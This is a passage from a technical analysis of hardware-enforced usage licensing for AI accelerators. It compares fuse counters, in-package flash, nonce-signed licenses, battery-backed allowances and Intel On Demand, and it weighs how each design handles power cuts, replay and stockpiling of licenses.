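### Tying outside data to fuses on the die

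A chip with some spare fuses can use ordinary flash safely, without a special memory chip. It encrypts and seals its data with a key that depends on the fuses:

Kₙ = KDF(S, "state", n)

Here S is the secret seed on the die, and n is the number of bits the chip has burned in one fuse field. Burning another bit changes the key to Kₙ₊₁. Older copies of the data are still genuine, but the chip can no longer read them.

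The chip could instead store n inside the sealed data and compare it with the value in the fuses, which is simpler and gives the same freshness guarantee. Deriving the key from n is safer if a dedicated circuit does it, because then even faulty firmware cannot open an old copy.

One burned bit can protect any amount of data, but each new version still costs a bit. The best use for these bits is probably to preserve an unused allowance while the power is off, when the write-once meter would lose it. The chip can save the allowance as follows:

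1. The operator asks the chip to shut down. The chip stops licensed work and will not resume it until it has restarted.
2. The chip seals the remaining allowance, say 60 hours, with Kₙ and writes it to the flash.
3. At the next start, the chip reads the record with Kₙ.
4. It burns the next bit, checks the burn and only then restores the 60 hours.
5. If the owner puts the same record back later, the chip derives Kₙ₊₁ and cannot read it.

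An owner gains nothing by hiding a saved record, buying another license and creating a second record under the same key, because restoring either record burns a bit and makes the other useless.

The chip should count used licenses in a separate fuse field. Then, if the owner erases the flash, the chip has no allowance left, but it still knows which licenses it has accepted. The two fields together need at most one bit per license and one per restart:

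bits used ≤ L + P

The 380 sample licenses and 500 power-ups require 880 bits, or 2,640 with three copies of each bit. The meter with daily quotas needed 6,975 bits. If the restart field fills up, the chip can still accept licenses, but it loses any unused allowance when the power goes off.

A sudden outage leaves no time for the first two steps unless the board has a capacitor that can power one last save. The owner loses allowance if that save is missing, and so has a reason to keep the capacitor working, unlike the owner of a chip with the simple hourly meter. The chip must stay stopped after such a save even if the power returns at once, or the owner could use the same hours twice.

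Caliptra's scheme for transferring a chip to a new owner includes the fuse counter from this design. In *ROM Fuses*, CHIPS Alliance defines a 256-bit field for it. The number of burned bits records the current state, and the read-only code burns the next bit when the state changes. Such a counter could make old ownership data unreadable in the way described above. But *ROM Fuses* does not specify whether the key for any data outside the die depends on the count, so it is unclear from that document whether Caliptra uses the full method.

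Microchip's newer root of trust also uses a counter for ownership transfers. Microchip's *CEC173X-TFLX Real Time Platform Root of Trust Controller* (2024) describes a "Replay Protected Monotonic Counter" container for the current owner's data but does not explain how it works.

### A memory die inside the package

The memory can also go inside the accelerator's package, as a small die made on an older process. In 2018, Tiwari of SST suggested to Semiconductor Engineering that makers of 16/14-nanometer car controllers could add a 28-nanometer flash die instead of waiting for flash on the newer process. Microchip's newer root of trust may already work this way, since Microchip calls its 2 or 4 megabytes of memory internal SPI flash, and "SPI flash" normally refers to a separate serial flash chip.

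This improves security because the owner can no longer reach the wires with ordinary soldering tools. To tap or replace the memory, the owner would have to open each package without damaging the accelerator. The maker can also pair the two dies during the package's final test, before a board manufacturer or a customer handles it.

The two dies still need the authenticated protocol. Without it, an owner who opened one package could read the memory, restore old copies and learn which wires to attack in the next package. With it, the owner would have to extract a key or change the charge in the memory cells of each die.

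Heat should not be a serious obstacle. Microchip's 28-nanometer flash keeps its data for over ten years at 125 °C, while NVIDIA qualifies the H100 with the GPU at 87 °C and its memory stacks at 95 °C. Chips for cars must withstand higher temperatures than an accelerator does. Geha of Cypress told Semiconductor Engineering that a die runs about 15 °C hotter than the outside of its package, so a car part rated for 125 °C needs a die that withstands about 140 °C, in practice 150 °C.

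The die itself would cost about 13 cents, assuming a processed 300-millimeter wafer costs $4,000. Each wafer yields about 30,000 dies of 2 square millimeters, so a million accelerators would need only 34 wafers. That is too few to justify a special design, so the accelerator company would do better to buy a standard die, such as the one SST and Deca are preparing.

Relying on a second supplier adds the risk of a parts shortage. NVIDIA could sell cards without the CEC1712 during the shortage because the GPU had its own root of trust. The maker of an accelerator that could not run without its paired memory die would not have that option.

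Assembling the flash die into the package probably costs more than the die itself. Accelerator packages already combine logic dies with stacks of memory, so the factories have the equipment to add another die. But every added die is another part that can fail after the expensive ones are in place. If it ruins one package in a thousand, and each package contains $5,000 worth of components, the average loss is $5 per accelerator, nearly 40 times the price of the flash die.

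The designer can reduce that loss by mounting the flash die on the package's outer base instead of on the silicon layer that links the logic to its memory stacks. Connections on the base are larger and easier to make, but also easier for an owner to reach.

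## Usage licenses: storing their state or renewing it at every power-up

How much a chip has to store depends on how its licenses work. If the issuer numbers the licenses, the chip has to remember the last number it accepted. If the issuer instead signs each license for a random number the chip has just generated, the chip needs no lasting record. With rewritable memory, the chip can keep both its license record and its unused allowance.

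These designs respond differently to a power cut. In the examples below, an accelerator runs at 2.4 gigahertz, and each license covers 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or 4.8 days. The accelerator accepts license 41 and loses power two days later, with 2.8 days left on the license.

### Numbered licenses

The firmware design by Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, uses numbered licenses. With a fuse counter, it would work as follows:

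1. The chip starts with 40 burned bits in its license counter and finds license 41 in the flash memory on its board.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, has a number above 40, grants a reasonable allowance and carries the issuer's signature.
3. It burns the next bit and sets a meter in volatile memory to 10¹⁵ cycles.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. When the power fails, the remaining 5.8 × 10¹⁴ cycles disappear.
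5. At the next start, the counter reads 41. The chip refuses license 41 and asks for license 42.

The owner loses 2.8 days of allowance but can restart at once if license 42 is already on the board. Petrie accepts this loss because preserving the allowance would require rewritable memory that the owner cannot write to.

Every power cut therefore costs a license. If cuts come at random, m days apart on average, a license of d days yields an average of

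m(1 − e^(−d/m))

days of work. With 500 cuts in five years, m is 3.65 days, so a 4.8-day license yields only 2.7 days of work and the chip uses about 680 licenses instead of 380. With one cut a month, it uses about 410.

On existing chips, the counter would have to fit in the tens or hundreds of eFuse bits that Petrie guesses are spare. If a chip has 100 spare bits, monthly power cuts could use up 60 of them in five years. That leaves 40 for licenses that run their full length, so each would have to last 46 days. With longer licenses, a power cut erases more allowance, and chips keep running for longer after the issuer stops renewing. A new chip can avoid this problem with a larger antifuse memory.

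### Licenses signed for a random number

For chips with no secure storage to spare, Petrie suggests that the chip request authorization each time it starts and include random data in the request. The 2025 off-switch design applies this idea to each of the thousands of security blocks on an accelerator. Each block controls a small but necessary piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data, and works independently:

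1. At power-on, the block's allowance is zero and its piece of logic does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a license for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and the nonce, then adds the license's amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and the logic stops when it reaches zero.

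In the example, the power cut erases both the allowance and the nonce. The block generates a new nonce at the next start, so the license from two days earlier no longer matches. A license still in transit when the power failed won't match either. The block must also discard each nonce after accepting a license for it, or the owner could submit the same license twice without a restart.

Replaying an old license would work only if a nonce repeated. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier license at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses. That many licenses corresponds to a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years. The paper's calculation lists only 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make the chance ten times smaller. A match would unlock only one block.

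The random number generator thus replaces the counter, and its quality matters as much as the counter's would. If a fault or an attack left only 20 unpredictable bits in each nonce, only about a million nonces would be possible. Renewing 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would then give the owner a valid license for nearly every possible nonce. Petrie recommends combining several sources of randomness so that an attacker has to bias them all.

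A block is small enough to repeat thousands of times on a chip. Its largest part, the circuit that checks signatures, takes about 9,000 logic gates, and the random number generator takes fewer than 100. At four transistors per gate, a block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

### Blocks that do not rely on random numbers or cryptography

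Because random number generators are hard to verify, Petrie proposes that some blocks form their nonces from a block ID and a license counter in antifuses. Daily licenses for five years use 1,825 bits, so Petrie allots 2,000 to each block. A power cut still erases the remaining usage allowance, so 500 cuts could raise the requirement to 2,325 bits. A chip with 1,000 such blocks would need 2 million antifuses at 2,000 bits each, 12 times the capacity of eMemory's largest N3P memory. This variant therefore suits only a minority of the blocks.

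It also needs a high voltage to write the antifuses, probably from a charge pump that several blocks share. Petrie warns that an attacker might disable this supply. The counter would then stop, the nonce would repeat and an old license would work again. The block can prevent this by confirming each burn before it grants the allowance, as a write-once usage meter does.

Another variant uses no cryptography, in case someone breaks the signature method. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, each nonce picks out 50 of them, and a valid license must contain those 50. Petrie estimates that 100 licenses would reveal at most half of the secret, so an attacker would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new license. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

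That estimate assumes the chip rarely restarts. With 60 monthly licenses and 500 power cuts, the block would use about 560 licenses and reveal 94% of the secret. An attacker who had kept all the licenses would typically have three bits left to guess, which takes at most eight attempts.

### A switch that waits for an "off" message

In the prototype described in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), the GPU runs by default until an outside monitor sends a 64-byte message that disables or slows it. A circuit checks the message with a stored secret key and a replay counter. Forzani implemented the circuit in the logic designs of two experimental GPUs, where checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles. He estimates that the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

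This is evidence that on-chip authentication adds little overhead. But the design still needs non-volatile memory, because the replay counter would have to survive a power cut to keep rejecting old messages, and the key needs permanent storage. The design also suits a cooperative data center better than a hostile owner, who could block the message. Petrie's blocks switch off without a license because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place.

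### Intel's license memory

The closest commercial precedent for storing licenses in a large processor is Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to unlock features of some Xeon server processors. In the procedure that Intel (2022) documents, software first writes a key certificate to non-volatile memory in the processor. It then writes a license that includes the processor's serial number. The processor checks the license with the key, and the feature becomes available after the next power cycle.

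Intel does not name the memory technology. Box's *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, which proposes a Linux driver, describes it only as "internal NVRAM". NVRAM usually means rewritable memory, and "internal" could refer to the logic die or to another die in the package. The first processors with On Demand used a 10-nanometer-class process, on which Intel is not known to offer embedded flash, so a small separate die is a reasonable guess. Write-once memory would also fit some of the evidence, since the stored number of licenses can only rise and Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand Troubleshooting* lists an error message for a processor with no space left. On Demand is therefore weak evidence that anyone has put rewritable license memory on an advanced logic die.

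Intel has not published how many writes the memory can take either, but the processor sets a warning flag when it has used 50%, 75% and 90% of them. It also limits how many keys and licenses software can install between power cycles. Intel stores that limit in three bits, so it cannot exceed seven. An accelerator with the same rule would have to power-cycle at least once every 34 days to install its 4.8-day licenses. If each license took effect only after a power cycle, as Intel's do, the accelerator would have to power-cycle for every license.

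These limits suited a product that customers unlocked once. Replay was also a smaller danger, because reinstalling a permanent license only unlocks a feature the customer has already bought. Usage-based licenses are closer to AI licensing. Under them, the processor counts how many seconds it has been on and how much each feature is used, and reports the totals in a "meter certificate". A customer who could restore an older count might pay less, so these counters need protection against replay.

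*Software Defined Silicon Implementation and Management* (Bartfai-Walcott, Berent and colleagues, 2022), an Intel patent application, describes stronger protection against license reuse, although Intel may not have built all of it. In this design, the chip has a version number that rises whenever it applies a license, and it rejects any license whose version is not higher than that number. It can also keep a list of used licenses and report attempts to reuse them to the manufacturer. After each change, it produces a certificate that lists its active features.

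An accelerator with secure rewritable memory could keep both the number 41 and the remaining 2.8 days. If it saved its meter every minute, it would lose at most a minute of allowance in the power cut and could resume without a new license.

Intel archived the public On Demand code in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* concludes that the company has abandoned the program, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that Intel's newer Granite Rapids processors lack the feature. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits already in processors they owned. Neither article suggests that the license memory failed.

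### Keeping the allowance on a battery

A battery could preserve the allowance without non-volatile memory by separately powering the few dozen bits of volatile memory that hold it. A typical coin cell holds about 220 milliampere-hours, enough to supply 1 microampere for 25 years, although the cell would probably deteriorate before then.

The owner can erase battery-backed memory by disconnecting the battery, so erasing it must never help the owner. The memory can safely hold an unused allowance, because a chip that loses its allowance only has to obtain a new license. Keeping the record of used licenses there is dangerous, because erasing that record would make them all valid again. Battery-backed memory therefore works well with nonces or a fuse counter, but cannot replace either one.

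A battery can also keep a clock running, which would let licenses expire. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, gives each license a compute budget and an expiry, which the chip enforces without a network connection. An owner would want to slow the clock to extend a license. O'Gara and colleagues suggest correcting the clock for temperature and pressure, and erasing the chip's licensing keys if the sensors report something abnormal. After losing all power, the clock would lose the date, and the chip would have to stop until the issuer sent it a signed time that included a fresh nonce.

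### How the designs compare

The table assumes 4.8-day licenses over five years, with between one power cut a month and 500 in total.

| | Numbered licenses in fuses | Licenses for a nonce | Allowance in rewritable memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting bits for license state | About 410 to 680 | None | About 70 |
| Loss in a power cut | Rest of the license | Rest of the license | Up to a minute |
| Requirement for restarting | Next license, which may already be on the board | New signatures from the issuer | None, if allowance remains |
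| Time offline | Until the owner's licenses run out | Until the allowance runs out or the power fails | Until the owner's licenses run out |
| On-chip record of past use | Number of licenses accepted | None after a restart | Total work done |

### Restarting 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a power cut stops a cluster of 10,000 accelerators that are, on average, halfway through their licenses. With numbered licenses, the owner loses 24,000 chip-days of allowance. If the next licenses are already on the boards, each chip burns one bit and the cluster restarts without contacting anyone. With allowances in rewritable memory, the owner loses at most 10,000 chip-minutes, or about seven chip-days.

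With nonces, the cluster has to wait for the issuer. If each accelerator has 1,000 blocks, the owner must send 10 million 16-byte nonces, or 160 megabytes. A typical signature takes 64 bytes, so the reply is at least 640 megabytes. A data center can easily transfer both. If the issuer signs 20,000 nonces a second, it needs a little over eight minutes, or about 80 minutes with 10,000 blocks per accelerator. The issuer could add signing machines, and would need spare capacity in case a regional blackout stopped several clusters at once.

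A failed connection is a bigger problem. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, so that owners have time to restore communication. This works while the chips have power, but after a power cut they have no allowance left to run on until the connection returns. A storm can easily knock out both power and the network. If the connection took six hours to come back, the cluster would lose 60,000 chip-hours of work. Petrie's emergency options include satellite links and carrying the messages on storage devices.

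Carrying messages by hand would not be practical for everyday failures. If each chip loses power 500 times in five years and the losses are independent, one of the 10,000 chips needs a new license every 32 seconds on average. A training program whose chips work in step may have to wait for that chip, unless the operator keeps spare chips powered and licensed.

Operators who keep their machines off the internet to protect secrets also worry about nonces. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so an inspector could not easily tell whether a compromised chip was hiding information in them. Petrie notes this concern and estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes per renewal. At 160 megabytes per cluster renewal, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take 6,250 renewals, but a single renewal could carry passwords or source code.

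### Stockpiling licenses

An owner can collect numbered licenses and keep running the chip after the issuer stops granting them. Twenty unused licenses would last up to 96 days, or less if the power failed. Petrie suggests that the issuer require proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before sending more. The chip could prove this by signing its current license number with its device key. If the issuer allowed only two unused licenses at a time, a chip could run for at most 14.4 days after the last one arrived, counting the license already in use. Keeping the allowance in rewritable memory does not change this limit.

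Nonces prevent an owner from saving licenses for a later restart, but Petrie's blocks add each new license to the existing balance, so an owner could request several in a row and build up a large balance while the power stayed on. A fixed maximum balance would prevent this. *Resourced Authority* proposes a similar hardware limit, a budget that no license can exceed, but limiting each license would not be enough by itself if the chip could add many licenses together.

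The blocks that use an ID and a counter lack this protection against stockpiling because their next nonces are predictable. An owner could request licenses for the next 20 counter values in advance. These would effectively be numbered licenses, so the issuer would need the same proof of use before sending more.

### What the issuer's own records can show

The issuer can limit a chip's total use without any record on the chip. If each license works only once, the chip's total work U cannot exceed the sum of the allowances issued to it:

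U ≤ A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

The same calculation works for a whole cluster. An H100 can perform at most about 540,000 operations per clock cycle at 16-bit precision, so a license for 10¹⁵ cycles allows up to 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations. O'Gara and colleagues cite a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Such a run at 16-bit precision would need at least 185,000 of these licenses. An issuer that had granted a company only 100,000 licenses could conclude that the company's licensed H100s had not completed such a run.

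The sum of the licenses issued is only an upper limit on the chip's work, because the issuer cannot tell whether the chip used its allowance or lost it in a power cut. With 500 cuts in five years, the licenses would add up to 80% more work than the chip had done. With one cut a month, the excess would be about 8%. An owner could also obtain extra licenses by pretending that a chip had often lost power. The sum also does not show when the chip used its allowance, whether it trained a model or answered questions, or which other chips it worked with.

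The blocks in Petrie's main design contain no secret, so a nonce does not identify the chip that generated it. The sum therefore limits the combined work of all the owner's chips, including any the issuer does not know about, but not the work of any one chip. An owner with 10,000 registered accelerators and 2,000 smuggled ones could request licenses for all 12,000 and blame the extra requests on power cuts.

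To prevent this, each chip could sign its nonces with a device key. The signing circuit would have to take the nonces directly from the chip's own blocks, or a registered chip could sign nonces from a smuggled one. The device key would also be a permanent secret, with the storage and extraction risks that hardwired public keys avoid. Numbered licenses already name the chip they are for, so the issuer can keep a separate sum for each chip.

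### Proof from the chip

A chip can supply better evidence than the issuer's records if it has a device key and a usage meter that keeps its count without power. Intel On Demand can sign hashes of the processor's license record and usage meter on request. A chip that kept its total work in secure rewritable memory could likewise sign that figure, along with a nonce from the issuer to show that the report was current. A chip with a fuse counter instead could prove only how many licenses it had accepted, and one that relied on nonce licenses alone would have no history to report after a restart.

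*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls on-chip metering the most technically ambitious type of monitoring, but notes that the H100 already counts calculations, memory accesses and data sent between chips to help programmers tune their software. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset these counters directly, so a meter for licensing would need protected versions. Petrie suggests that future security blocks could keep a shared log of the work they allowed. That log would need signing keys and storage that keeps its contents through a power cut.

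### What firmware still needs from fuses

Petrie estimates that developers could build a first version of the firmware design in about three months and a more robust one in six, and could then install it on chips already in use. Security blocks require a new generation of chips. But when firmware checks the licenses, protection depends on which firmware the chip runs, so nonces alone are not enough.

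The chip still needs fuses for the hash of the maker's key and for the minimum firmware version, which keeps the owner from going back to a release without licensing. It also needs a device ID if licenses name a chip, and a private key if it has to sign reports. The issuer's public key needs no fuses because Petrie puts it in the signed firmware.

On a chip already in a data center, the owner also has to raise the minimum version after installing the new firmware. Petrie suggests that regulators could require proof of this as a condition of future chip purchases. The security blocks do not depend on such updates, because their circuits check the licenses whatever firmware the chip runs. But the maker cannot repair a flaw in the blocks after the chip leaves the factory.
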